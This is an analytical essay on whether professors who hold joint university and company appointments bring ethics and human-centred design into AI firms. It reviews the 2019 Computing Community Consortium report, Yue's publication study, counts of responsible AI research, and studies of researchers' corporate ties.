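# Joint academic and corporate appointments as a route for ethics and human-centred design into AI companies

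## What joint appointments are and what is claimed for them

A person with a joint appointment, also called a dual affiliation, holds a university job and works for a company at the same time. Joint appointments have become common in artificial intelligence, where a professor may supervise doctoral students for part of the week and work at Google, Meta or NVIDIA for the rest. Universities accept them mainly to keep staff they would otherwise lose, and companies want the expertise and a way to meet good students.

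In June 2019 a working group of the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computer scientists set research directions, proposed a further benefit. *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (Patel, Rexford and colleagues, 2019) described a potential for "principles and values from the academy", such as ethics and human-centred approaches, to inform company products and roadmaps (plans of which products to build or which research to fund, and in what order). Three of the authors worked at universities (Shwetak Patel at Washington, Jennifer Rexford at Princeton, Greg Morrisett at Cornell) and the fourth, Benjamin Zorn, at Microsoft. They wrote a year after computer scientists had argued in public over whether dual affiliation harms universities.

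The claim takes up one short passage in the body of the report. Patel and colleagues observed that discussions of working with industry had mostly concerned technical knowledge, computing resources and data. Some of their interviewees had hinted that a person who works in both academia and industry also brings a company a new way of looking at its problems. They reasoned that academic principles that shaped a company's products would reach the millions of people who use them, and that consumers might put more trust in a product with a clear academic influence. They named no product or roadmap that had changed in this way and did not describe how a professor's principles would get into one. The idea seems to have come late, because the interim version that the Computing Community Consortium (2019) published in March has nearly the same list of conclusions without it.

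Their evidence came from about a year of interviews and conversations with senior academics, people in industry and government officials. They began with self-driving cars and moved on to health, connected devices and AI. They acknowledged having no "detailed objective measures" of the trends they described.

Patel and colleagues also gave much more space to companies' influence on universities than to professors' influence on companies. They had anecdotes of the first but mostly only hoped for the second. A company that pays for half of a professor's week may expect the professor to steer their research, and perhaps their students' research, toward its products and deadlines. Patel and colleagues knew of students who complained quietly that they saw less of their adviser because they did not work on the company's problems. A professor with a stake in one company may also find it harder to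 judge a competitor's work fairly.

### The forms such posts take

In concurrent employment, the professor is on both the university's and the company's payroll. UIDP (2020), an association of universities and companies that works on how the two collaborate, reserves the term joint employment for a recurring split of working time that lasts for years, which excludes consulting and sabbaticals. The arrangement may start with a joint recruitment, because the professor wants it, or because a company buys the professor's start-up. In an early AI case, the London company DeepMind recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, the year Google bought it. *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?* (Matthews, 2018) reports that three of them stayed on as Oxford professors and that Google gave their departments a seven-figure sum.

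A professor on extended leave keeps the university post but steps back from some or all of its duties for a fixed or renewable period. The computer science school at the University of Washington has unusually explicit rules for this, which UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) sets out. The first two years fall under the university's ordinary leave policy. After that, a professor can apply for up to 33% leave with no time limit, or up to 50% for at most four years, subject to a yearly review. After four years at the higher level, the professor either drops back to 33% or resigns half of the university post and continues in both roles indefinitely. Ed Lazowska, a professor at the school, said that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero." In January 2024, 19 of the school's 75 tenure-track professors were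 in joint employment.

Some companies run standing programmes for part-time scholars. Amazon takes academics at all career stages, part-time or during a sabbatical, while they keep their university positions. According to an account published by Columbia Engineering, it added a visiting post in 2020. Amazon aims this post at academics who are close to tenure or have just received it. Visiting posts at other companies tend to be shorter. In UIDP's *1-Minute Survey* (2023), three of the 28 companies that replied (11%) had a dedicated summer sabbatical programme. Professors on summer visits also hold both roles, though only for a few months.

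How academics divide their week matters a good deal for the 2019 claim, because they can advise a company in one day a week but can run a laboratory there in four. Several universities told Patel and colleagues that the usual split had changed. It had been one day a week of consulting plus the summer (20/80, with the company's share first), but by 2019 it was often 50/50, or even 80/20, which left one day for the university. In some cases the arrangement had no end date. One reason they gave was that many research problems now needed computing on a scale that universities could not afford.

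Professors do not usually seem to take joint appointments to improve a company's ethics. Murray Shanahan, who combined a chair at Imperial College London with research at DeepMind, told Matthews that the main attraction was full-time research with "fabulous resources" and no other academic duties. The motives UIDP lists are talent, research, teaching, innovation, joint ventures and equipment. Amazon's *A new paradigm for partnership between industry and academia* includes society at large among those who should gain from a partnership, but Amazon's scholars programme recruits for technical challenges. If academic values enter a company this way, they would mostly be a by-product of hiring someone for other reasons, unless the professor's own field is fairness, privacy or design.

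### Secrecy, intellectual property and leave

Patel and colleagues found that even professors who spend only one day a week at a company often sign employee contracts with non-disclosure and non-compete terms. Some contracts also restrict what the professor may tell others about the company role, which is hard to reconcile with university codes that require disclosure. Computing, unlike medicine, has no general custom of declaring every affiliation.

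Limits on publication are harder for outsiders to confirm. A DeepMind spokeswoman told Matthews that the company did not influence whom its dual-affiliated researchers worked with elsewhere, but did not answer questions about whether it restricted what they could publish. Shanahan had wondered before joining whether he would still be free to speak to the press. After a year, he said "so far, so good".

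Patel and colleagues found several ways of handling intellectual property. In one, the company automatically receives a free, non-exclusive licence to whatever the professor produces at the university. In another, the professor keeps company work separate from university work. Some professors avoid the problem by putting everything in the public domain. Universities also have their own rules. The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's *Scope and Binding Effect of the Policy* bars faculty from working on the university's intellectual property in an outside job unless the parties have a formal agreement. Students need to know about such terms before they join a laboratory, since a company may have first rights to what they invent there.

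Many universities cap extended leave at two or three years. Patel and colleagues thought this too short for much of what companies want, such as building a new laboratory. Some departments had responded by offering untenured positions or permanently cutting the professor's hours. Other institutions reject joint appointments altogether. The Max Planck Society, Germany's large network of basic research institutes, had none in 2018, and its president, Martin Stratmann, told Matthews that the society wanted to set its own rules and had its own ethics councils.

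### What anyone has measured since

Patel and colleagues wanted the Computing Research Association (CRA), the parent organisation of the Computing Community Consortium, or a similar body to take baseline measurements, monitor the trend and survey which departments and subjects it affected. They also recommended measuring its impact, but the steps they listed concern its extent. One could not tell from a count of professors with company posts whether any product changed because of them. The consortium had already recommended finding a way to measure and benchmark dealings between industry and academia, as the first item in an earlier list of recommendations.

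Zorn presented the report to the CRA's board in July 2019, and the Computing Community Consortium (2019) noted a "strong positive response". According to the Computing Research Association's *CRA Committee on Industry/Academia Interactions Releases Report*, a committee that included Patel and Zorn followed up in January 2020 with a survey of 221 heads of computing departments, and 105 answered. They reported substantial and growing engagement with industry, with more good effects than bad. Larger departments tended to be more engaged. Department heads probably know which of their professors work for companies, but they see little of what those professors achieve there.

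A second round focused on joint appointments. Wright (2024), in *CRA-Industry Dual Appointment Community Survey*, invited departments to describe their arrangements, benefits and concerns. The report that followed in July 2025 drew on surveys and more than 20 long interviews. The summary in the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025) lists benefits for companies, including access to new research, a stronger supply of recruits and more innovation, but does not list ethics or human-centred design among them. The advice is mostly administrative and covers writing down expectations, managing conflicts of interest and perhaps restricting the posts to tenured professors.

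Two months later, *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (Hall, Jain and Sarkar, 2025) reported on a CRA workshop and recommended, as the last of five points, that universities and companies establish metrics for the impact of their collaboration. Six years after the 2019 report, people in the same organisation were still asking for this impact to be measured. The workshop's findings include ethics, but as something to teach students.

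The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departures to industry made up 7.5% of the faculty losses that computing departments reported in 2025. For AI, *What should the roles of academia and industry be*, part of the 2021 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study, cites a count of 131 professors who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 and another 90 who took reduced academic roles. Those 90 are the closest these figures come to a count of joint appointments.

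One study, of 7,773 European researchers, did test whether joint appointments affect collaboration. It used data gathered by the European Commission from 2011 onward and found, according to Times Higher Education's *Dual appointments ‘fail to improve’ collaboration with industry* (2018), that researchers jointly employed by a commercial organisation were less likely than others to collaborate outside academia. This is some evidence against the assumption that a second post automatically increases contact between academia and industry. But the finding is a correlation, and neither it nor the results the CRA has summarised address whether a company changed a product or a plan because of a professor's principles.

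### Ethics, human-centred design and four levels of influence

Patel and colleagues did not define ethics or human-centred approaches, but both terms have fairly specific meanings in companies. Ethics mostly means responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI systems. The AI100 panel's examples are typical: bias in models that learn from data, fairness in automated decisions, privacy in data collection, and social media feeds that polarise their readers. This is narrower than what a philosopher would mean by ethics, because a team can test a product thoroughly for bias without asking whether the company should build it.

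Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs and abilities of its users, and testing it with them. A team designing a hospital alarm this way would watch nurses at work, find out which alarms they ignore and why, and try early versions on a ward. A product can suit its users well and still be unethical, for example if it collects more data about them than it should.

A dual-role researcher, someone with a university post and a company role at once, could influence a company at four levels:

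- The research agenda. A professor who heads a company laboratory might persuade it to fund work on training models without exposing personal data.
- Internal tools and guidance. A part-time scholar might write the test that engineers run to see whether a model makes more errors for women than for men.
- A shipped product. A professor of design might get a company to rebuild a confusing privacy menu after watching people fail to use it.
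- A decision to release or withhold. In 2019 OpenAI released the parameters of its language model GPT-2 in stages, a decision that AI100 describes without tracing it to any professor.

Influence at one level may not carry over to another. A company can employ a large fairness research group and still ship the same product it would have shipped without one, and engineers can leave a good internal test unused. The 2019 claim refers to products and roadmaps, so it covers the research agenda and the shipped product. It does not mention holding a product back, which is probably where acting on a professor's principles would cost a company the most.

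### Why influence is hard to measure

To credit a joint appointment with a change, one has to know what the company would have done without it, and nobody can observe this counterfactual. Suppose a company with a professor on its staff tests eight of its ten products for bias, while a similar company without one tests five. The difference is three products, but if the first company had already planned to test seven, the professor accounts for only one of those three.

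Such plans are quite likely, because companies have their own reasons to act. The AI100 panel pointed out that a company that wants to keep its customers satisfied has strong incentives to deal with privacy and fairness, although these don't guarantee that it will do so well. Comparing the same company before and after the appointment does not solve the problem, because a new law or a scandal at a competitor may come in the same year.

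Comparisons between companies are also distorted by selection effects, which are differences caused by who ends up in a setting rather than by a change in the setting. Companies tend to hire people who already agree with them, and professors pick companies they find acceptable. Shanahan told Matthews that one reason he was comfortable at DeepMind was its "strong ethical ethos". That may well have been accurate, but if the ethos was there when he arrived, its presence afterwards is no evidence of his influence. The bias can also run the other way. A company with a poor record on privacy may hire a privacy professor because it has a lot to repair, and it would then look worse than its competitors even if the professor was doing a great deal of good. One cannot tell which way a comparison errs without knowing why the company hired that person.

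Secrecy makes these problems worse. Evidence of who proposed what, who objected and what the managers then decided would settle a case, but it is held in internal documents and in the memories of people under non-disclosure agreements. The evidence that becomes public is unlikely to be a fair sample, since a company has far more reason to publicise a professor's idea that it adopted than one that it turned down.

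One cannot count on professors to fill the gap either. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also chief scientist at Uber, told Matthews that he would speak out if something there did not meet his ethical standards. Even if he did, professors who speak out in public have usually failed to persuade the company in private, so the public would not see the cases where they succeeded. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former Google employee, said he would probably never criticise a company by name unless it was doing something really bad, because the university usually had a bigger relationship with it to protect.

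Outsiders have more evidence about the research agenda than about the other three levels, because researchers publish papers that list their names, affiliations and dates.

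## Publication records: what the same researcher writes for a university and for a company

Many dual-role researchers write papers with university colleagues and with company colleagues in the same year. Comparing the two sets of papers is unusually direct because the researcher's ability and reputation are roughly the same for both. Daniel Yue, then a doctoral student at Harvard Business School, made this comparison in *I, Google* (2023). Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed both a university and a company on the same paper, and assembled 77,847 records of what they published in the years when they did so.

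The study is still a working paper. In an August CV, Yue (2024) listed it as in preparation for submission to *Management Science*, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

Yue studied how companies affect professors' work, to find out whether companies help or harm science. The 2019 claim is about influence in the other direction, from professors to company research. Yue's results are still relevant to it, because a professor who brought academic concerns into company research would presumably write company papers much like their university papers. If the two sets differ a lot, the professor either failed to bring those concerns into the company's research or never tried.

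### How the comparison works

Papers with company authors get far more citations. At the top AI conferences, they averaged 115 citations within five years, compared with 38 for papers without company involvement. Much of this gap is a selection effect, since companies hire researchers whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Among papers by dual-affiliated researchers, the raw gap was much smaller, at about 41 citations compared with 24.

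To find these researchers, Yue started with 82,359 papers from leading AI conferences in Scopus, a large publication database, and added their authors' other publications. For each person who had ever listed a university and a company together, Yue kept papers from the years when they did so, excluding papers with more than ten authors. Each record pairs one paper with one researcher, so a paper with two dual-affiliated authors counts twice. The 77,847 records cover about 62,000 different papers.

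The people in the sample are mostly senior (half had published their first paper by 2002), and most listed two affiliations in only one year. The method misses professors who work for a company but never publish under its name. Apple and Amazon are probably under-represented because, according to Yue, they typically don't let their researchers publish.

Yue scored each paper from 0 to 1 for company involvement by averaging over its authors. A professor who lists both employers counts as one half. A paper by that professor and three company colleagues scores 0.875, while one by the same professor and three doctoral students scores 0.125. More than half of the records score 0, and only 5% score 1.

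The regression then estimates how citations change with this score, using a separate baseline for each researcher in each year. This means Yue compared a professor's company papers from 2015, for example, with the same professor's university papers from that year. Yue also adjusted for which universities were on the paper and how experienced the co-authors were. Without the adjustment for experience, company papers could appear to do better just because a professor's company colleagues may be more senior than their students.

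### A model of who picks which project

Yue explained the results with a small model. A researcher has several project ideas, each with a scientific value S and a value to the company F. The researcher picks the idea with the highest S at a university, but the one with the highest F at a company. The company influences this choice through an employment contract, a publication review committee, or just the interests of the colleagues it has chosen. It then supplies computing power, data and engineers, which multiply the quality of the finished paper by a factor of R. At a university, R is 1.

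Suppose a researcher can either audit a system for fairness or make a model run faster, and company resources double the quality of either kind of work. The doubling is an invented figure.

| Project | S | F | Quality at a university (R = 1) | Quality at a company (R = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | 9 | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Faster model | 6 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

The university researcher does the audit and writes a paper of quality 9, while the company researcher speeds up the model and writes a paper of quality 12. The company's paper is better even though the company passed over the better idea. Someone who looked only at citations would conclude that the company had been good for science, which would be true in a sense, but they would miss that nobody at the company did the audit.

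The company would choose the audit over the faster model only if the audit's F rose from 2 to above 8. A law could do this, for example by banning the sale of unaudited models, and so could a large customer who refused to buy without an audit. If customer demand raised F only to 7, the company would still choose the faster model. Extra resources wouldn't change the choice either, because they would improve whichever paper the company chose.

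The model leaves out the professor's principles, since it assumes that a researcher at the company maximises F. One could add them by supposing that the company picks the project with the highest F + w × S, where w is the weight it gives to the professor's view of what is scientifically worthwhile. With the numbers above, the company picks the audit only if 2 + 9w is greater than 8 + 6w, which means w must be greater than 2. It would have to care more than twice as much about scientific value as about value to itself, which seems a lot for a part-time employee to bring about. It may be easier for the professor to change the company's estimate of F, for example by showing managers that the company's AI model fails for a group of customers who will leave if nobody fixes it. That would be real influence, although it would work through the company's interests rather than its respect for academic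 values.

The model also implies that resources have to be quite large before company papers are better on average, unless companies and scientists want similar things. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a researcher has ten ideas, and that S is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the university paper has an average quality of about 8.1. If F is unrelated to S, the company's favourite idea has an average S of only 5, and R must exceed 1.6 for the company paper to be better on average. If the correlation between S and F is 0.5, the company's favourite has an average S of about 6.5, and an R of about 1.25 is enough.

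Yue's example of a project that suited both sides is a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google on distillation, a method for training a small neural network, which is cheaper to run, to imitate a large one. The paper continued Hinton's academic work, mattered to a company that wanted AI to run on phones, and had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023. A professor whose idea of good research coincides with the company's needs can do very well there. The model leaves open how often the two coincide for ethics.

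### Citations and subjects

Yue estimated that a paper with full company involvement received 12% to 44% more citations than a paper with none by the same researcher in the same year, after adjusting for how often papers in each field get cited. The range is wide because a few papers have very high citation counts. The lowest estimate uses logarithms, which reduce the effect of these outliers, and the highest uses a Poisson model, a standard method for counts. An ordinary linear model of raw citations gave a gain of 24%, which was not statistically significant.

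These figures describe a change in score from 0 to 1, which is rare among papers by dual-role researchers. When Yue compared papers with more than half company involvement to all the others, the logarithmic estimate was about 7%. In the strictest version, which compared papers within the same journal or conference, the estimate for a change from 0 to 1 fell to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. That version may be too strict, because company resources might help by getting a paper into a better conference.

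Two other results fit the model. The advantage was largest among the most successful papers. Full company involvement made a paper 54% more likely to be in the top 5% for citations. The advantage was also larger at companies that published more research, which Yue used as a stand-in for their resources.

The results on subject area are more relevant to the 2019 claim. Full company involvement added 6.8 percentage points to the chance that a paper was classed as computer science and 1.7 points to the chance for engineering. It lowered the chance for medicine by 2.6 points and for biochemistry by 2.3. Only about 5% and 3% of these researchers' papers were in those two fields, so the relative falls were 53% and 74%. Physics fell by about 10%. The arts and humanities rose slightly, but only because Scopus files many language-processing conferences under that heading.

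Yue also estimated a coefficient for the social sciences, probably the closest label for a good deal of work on ethics, but plotted it without giving a number or discussing it. Yue had classed the social sciences in advance among the subjects that fit companies' interests less well.

Yue read the shift as a sign that companies steer researchers toward commercially useful topics. The resulting policy advice was to spend public money on AI projects that matter to society but do not interest companies, such as applications in medicine and the earth sciences. This advice assumes that companies' priorities will not change, and such spending would be less necessary if joint appointments reliably changed them.

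### Joelle Pineau's papers from 2018

Yue illustrated the method with Joelle Pineau, a McGill University professor who also led research at Facebook. In 2018 Pineau and co-authors from industry published "Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters", on why results in reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) are hard to reproduce. That year she also published three papers with only university co-authors, one on adapting cancer treatment in mice, one on the ethical challenges of dialogue systems that learn from data, and one on how a smart wheelchair and its user can share control.

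Both the ethics paper and the one closest to human-centred design came from the university side, which seems to fit Yue's pattern and count against the 2019 claim. But Yue chose these four papers as an illustration, and they also show how hard it is to infer values from a publication list.

The subject labels are a difficulty because Scopus assigns them to whole journals and conferences, not to individual papers. The paper on dialogue systems appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society run by two computing associations, so it would probably count as computer science, which Yue treats as a subject that suits companies. An ethics paper could therefore raise the measure of commercial alignment, and a company that published on fairness at computing conferences would look more commercial than one that published as many papers on tumours. Yue repeated the test with labels for individual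 papers and got a similar pattern, with information technology up and clinical medicine down. Labelling each paper deals with those in the wrong category, but the categories are still academic disciplines, and none of them measures ethics or human-centred design.

The paper with industry co-authors also complicates a simple reading, because it deals with making results reproducible, which is a core academic value. Perhaps academic principles enter company research more easily as standards for how to do the work than as choices of what to work on. A single paper cannot establish that, and subject labels would not show it.

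The university papers are also an imperfect control group. Yue classified papers by the authors' employers, not by who funded the work, so some of the papers counted as purely academic had company funding. According to a newspaper profile that Yue quotes, Google, Samsung and Huawei funded Pineau's healthcare research at McGill. Such funding would tend to make the two sets of papers more alike than if the university research were independent.

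Pineau could also have talked informally with colleagues at Facebook about the ethical problems of dialogue systems, and her publication list for 2018 would be the same even if they had changed a system as a result.

### Did the company change the research, or only house part of it?

Yue's regression controls for differences between researchers, but not for differences between the ideas that one researcher takes to each employer. A professor may develop an idea about tumours at the university because the partner hospital is there, and an idea about large language models at the company because the computers are there. In that case, the company would not have changed what the professor studies. Yue acknowledged the problem and described the main citation estimate as a "conditional correlation".

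Yue argued against this objection for citations. If researchers take their best ideas to the company, the most plausible reason is that company resources do more for good ideas, so resources still explain the citation advantage. This seems reasonable, but it does not apply to the subjects of papers. Professors may do their medical work at the university whether their medical ideas are good or bad, and that would be enough to explain the fall in medicine.

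AI researchers Yue talked to suggested that people with two posts carefully manage which projects belong to which employer, because they worry about companies interfering with ideas from the university. Yue cited this as evidence that researchers do not pick an affiliation after finishing a paper. It also makes it likely that they sort their ideas between the two employers at the start.

One of Yue's robustness tests supports the same conclusion. It covers only papers on which the researcher had already worked with every co-author, which leaves less scope to choose a team to suit an idea. In this sample, the shift toward computer science fell from 6.8 to 3.2 percentage points, and the decline in medicine shrank from 2.6 points to 0.8 and was no longer statistically significant. The sample is half the size of the full one, so the estimates are noisier, but I would not expect noise alone to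 fully explain the differences.

 Sorting probably accounts for part of the shift.

Sorting would count against the 2019 claim, because a professor who keeps the ethics project at the university to protect it from the company is not bringing it into the company's research agenda. But it would also mean that the obstacle is partly the professor's own caution, which the company could reduce by promising not to interfere.

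Companies may also stop papers from being published. Yue wrote that there was ample informal evidence of this, but argued that it could not explain the citation advantage, because a company would block papers that hurt its business, and these need not be the scientifically weak ones. By the same reasoning, a company would block a paper showing that its product treats some users badly. Published papers could therefore understate how much ethics work a company does, and the missing papers would tend to be the most critical ones.

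The most basic problem, which better labels would not solve, is that Yue compared the same professor's work for different employers. Testing the 2019 claim would require comparing the same company with and without the professor. For instance, a study could check whether a company's other researchers publish more on privacy after a privacy professor joins, and compare them with researchers at a similar company that tried to hire the same person and failed. This would give a better estimate of what would have happened without the hire, though only for the research agenda.

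Even then, a publication record covers only the part of a company's roadmap that the company is willing to disclose. A company can build a professor's privacy method into a product without publishing anything about it.

### Mixed teams and researchers who leave

Comparisons of whole teams give another hint about whether academics bring a different way of thinking. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by whether the authors came from universities, companies or both. They measured novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median novelty score for purely academic teams was 2.8 times that for purely industrial ones. Industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers, and they disproportionately cited each other.

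Academics who worked with industry colleagues gained citations, but papers by mixed teams were less novel than those by academic teams. If a few academics were enough to bring in a new perspective, as some of the 2019 interviewees hinted, one would expect mixed teams to score higher on novelty. The evidence is fairly weak, because Liang and colleagues compared different people, and companies may seek out academics for conventional projects. Novelty was also measured by how unusual a paper's reference list was, which is only distantly related to ethical principles.

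Most AI researchers at companies do not have a university post. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records and found that 68% worked in industry by 2019. They also found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. This is only a rough guide to how common joint appointments may be, because it includes second jobs of any kind and leaves out consulting, which the employment records do not cover.

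Researchers who moved to industry outright published much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with researchers of the same age and field who moved from one academic job to another, so that everyone compared had been willing to change jobs. Three years later, those who had gone to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group, and their patents had risen by 530%. The patent increase is so large partly because academics rarely patent.

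Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found something similar with different data. They followed about 150,000 computer science researchers and compared those who joined one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, the company group's output had fallen by about 57% relative to the academics', with a fall of 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. They warned that some researchers may publish unusually much just before a move in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the fall.

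The larger decline outside AI matters because much research on privacy, security and how people use computers appears at conferences outside AI. Miserocchi and colleagues did not report these topics separately, but their results suggest that researchers with broad interests tend to publish on a narrower range of topics after joining a large company. The movers produced more of the most highly cited papers in AI and fewer of those in the rest of computer science.

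Studies of the quality of researchers' work after they move to companies are harder to reconcile with Yue's finding that company papers receive more citations. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards.

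The two findings may describe different stages. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of about 60,000 AI researchers, found that those who moved to industry saw their citations rise at first, but that the gain faded the longer they stayed. Most of the people in Yue's sample listed two affiliations in only one year, so Yue may have mostly captured the early rise. Alternatively, keeping a university post may protect researchers from the decline by giving them students and ideas that the company did not choose. That would be a reason to prefer joint appointments to outright moves, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

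The fall in publishing also limits what can be learned from papers about researchers who have become heavily involved with a company. Those who move from writing papers to working on products leave fewer public records just as they get closer to the decisions that the 2019 claim is about. The rise in patents shows that many of them keep inventing, but a patent for a ranking method does not record whether its inventor argued for testing it on the people it ranks.

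## Company spending on responsible AI research and company ties among ethics researchers

A professor who wants a company to take fairness seriously will probably get further if the company already has staff working on it. These staff can turn the professor's ideas into tests and code, and they are there on days when the professor is at the university. Companies rarely publish their budgets for this kind of work, so researchers have counted papers instead.

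Other researchers have counted how many academics who study AI and social media have financial or working ties to technology companies. Critics see these ties as a sign that companies have captured ethics research, influencing which harms academics study and what they conclude. This criticism matters to the 2019 claim because a job that gives a professor access to a company also brings the professor under some of its influence.

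### How much responsible AI research companies publish

The largest count comes from Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. They defined AI firms as those that own at least one AI patent, and compared about 680,000 papers these firms published between 2010 and 2022 with 5.3 million papers from 100 leading US universities. They identified the papers on responsible AI with a trained classifier and, separately, with keywords suggested by experts. Nearly 90% of the firms had published nothing on the subject.

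That figure depends on a very broad definition of an AI firm. A tractor maker with one patent on spotting weeds would count, although few people would expect it to publish on ethics.

Among firms that publish AI research, only 11.2% did what Ahmed and colleagues considered substantive work on responsible AI. Even the leading AI firms produced much less research on responsible AI than conventional AI research, and less than leading universities did. Company papers also covered a narrower range of topics, with less on moral questions and environmental harm.

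Other figures are more favourable. Ahmed and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, which recorded a 71% rise in one year in papers with company co-authors at leading responsible AI conferences. Both findings can be true, because a few large companies can publish far more while most firms still publish nothing.

To find out whether companies use this research, Ahmed and colleagues also analysed more than 32 million citations from US patents to scientific papers. Company patents rarely cited work on responsible AI. Of all these counts, this one is the closest to products, and it suggests that the academic literature on ethics has had little effect on what companies invent, although patents are a poor measure of that effect. Inventors cite work that their invention builds on, and a paper that persuaded a company to drop a feature would not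 lead to a patent. Timing may also partly explain why these citations are rare, because the list of AI patents ends in 2018, the year the sample of papers from leading responsible AI conferences begins.

A newer count is more favourable to the largest companies. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. By these counts, safety and reliability made up about 15% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

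The companies worked mostly on alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that only academics now gave attention to research on ethics and bias. Just 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. The researchers suggested that companies have an incentive to play down problems with products already on sale. A professor working at one of these companies would therefore find many colleagues who work on alignment but few who publish on how a released product treats different groups of users.

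Neither count can show what dual-role researchers contributed. Strauss and colleagues assigned each author to a single institution, so a professor who listed both the University of Washington and Meta would appear under only one.

Companies that invest in responsible AI often have reasons unrelated to any professor. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on company practice, found that staff frequently point to existing or expected regulation to win support for this work. Recruitment is another reason. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the responsible AI principles of more than 8,700 firms and linked them to job advertisements, publications and patents. They argued that because AI scientists strongly favour responsible practices, firms have to commit to such principles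 to attract the best of them. If so, academics may influence companies before being hired, or even if they turn the job down. However, a firm can publish principles to please applicants without changing its products.

Ahmed and colleagues think firms should do their own research on responsible AI partly to build absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise outside knowledge and put it to use. On this view, a fairness professor would achieve least at a firm where nobody else works on fairness. But such a firm also has the most to learn, so a first appointment there might make more difference than a tenth at Microsoft. None of these counts can show which effect is larger.

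### How many researchers have company ties

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made the best-known charge of corporate capture in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had funded academics for decades, partly to delay regulation. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they examined had at some point worked for or received money from a large technology company. In 2022 Young and colleagues raised similar concerns about FAccT, a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Ahmed and colleagues cite them among scholars who feared that companies would come to set the agenda for responsible AI research.

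Three later studies measured company ties across whole sets of papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences for company funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) used the affiliations that authors list on papers about language processing. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked outside the papers, searching public records for authors' past links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft.

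| Study | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 at ten AI conferences | The authors acknowledge company funding | 10% (2018–2022) |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | 58,687 on language processing | An author lists a company affiliation | 28% (2000–2024) |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals | An author recently had funding from, a job at or a joint paper with one of four companies | 49% |

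The shares differ largely because the studies define company ties differently, so they do not show that social media research has more ties than AI research. The second study would count a Google engineer who writes a paper as part of the job, but the first might not, because the engineer has no reason to thank Google for a grant.

The share of company-funded papers at the AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies have moved some of their work to preprints and their own websites. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for those that acknowledged no funding. However, funding type explains less than 2% of the variance in citations between individual papers, which is the square of the 0.133 correlation that Gnewuch and Ruas report.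 They mistakenly take the correlation itself as the share of variance and give the figure as 13.3%.

In language processing, the share of papers with a company author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg call every such paper a conflict of interest. Under the definition they use, from professional ethics, a person has a conflict if some interest tends to make their judgement less reliable in a role where others depend on it, so a person can have a conflict and still judge well. About 90% of the papers with a company author also had an author from outside industry, so most came from some form of collaboration. Joint appointments probably account for a small part of these collaborations. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of 22 million articles across the sciences in which fewer than 5% of authors with several affiliations combined a university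 with a company.

The social media study has the smallest sample but the most careful search, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked every funding and employment tie by hand. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, but ties appeared on half of the papers because a few well-connected people write many of the papers. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all ties, measured by adding up each author's years of funding from or collaboration with each company. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie.

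Researchers with company ties also often help decide what gets published. Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34% had a tie, as did about 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as the 82 named ones.

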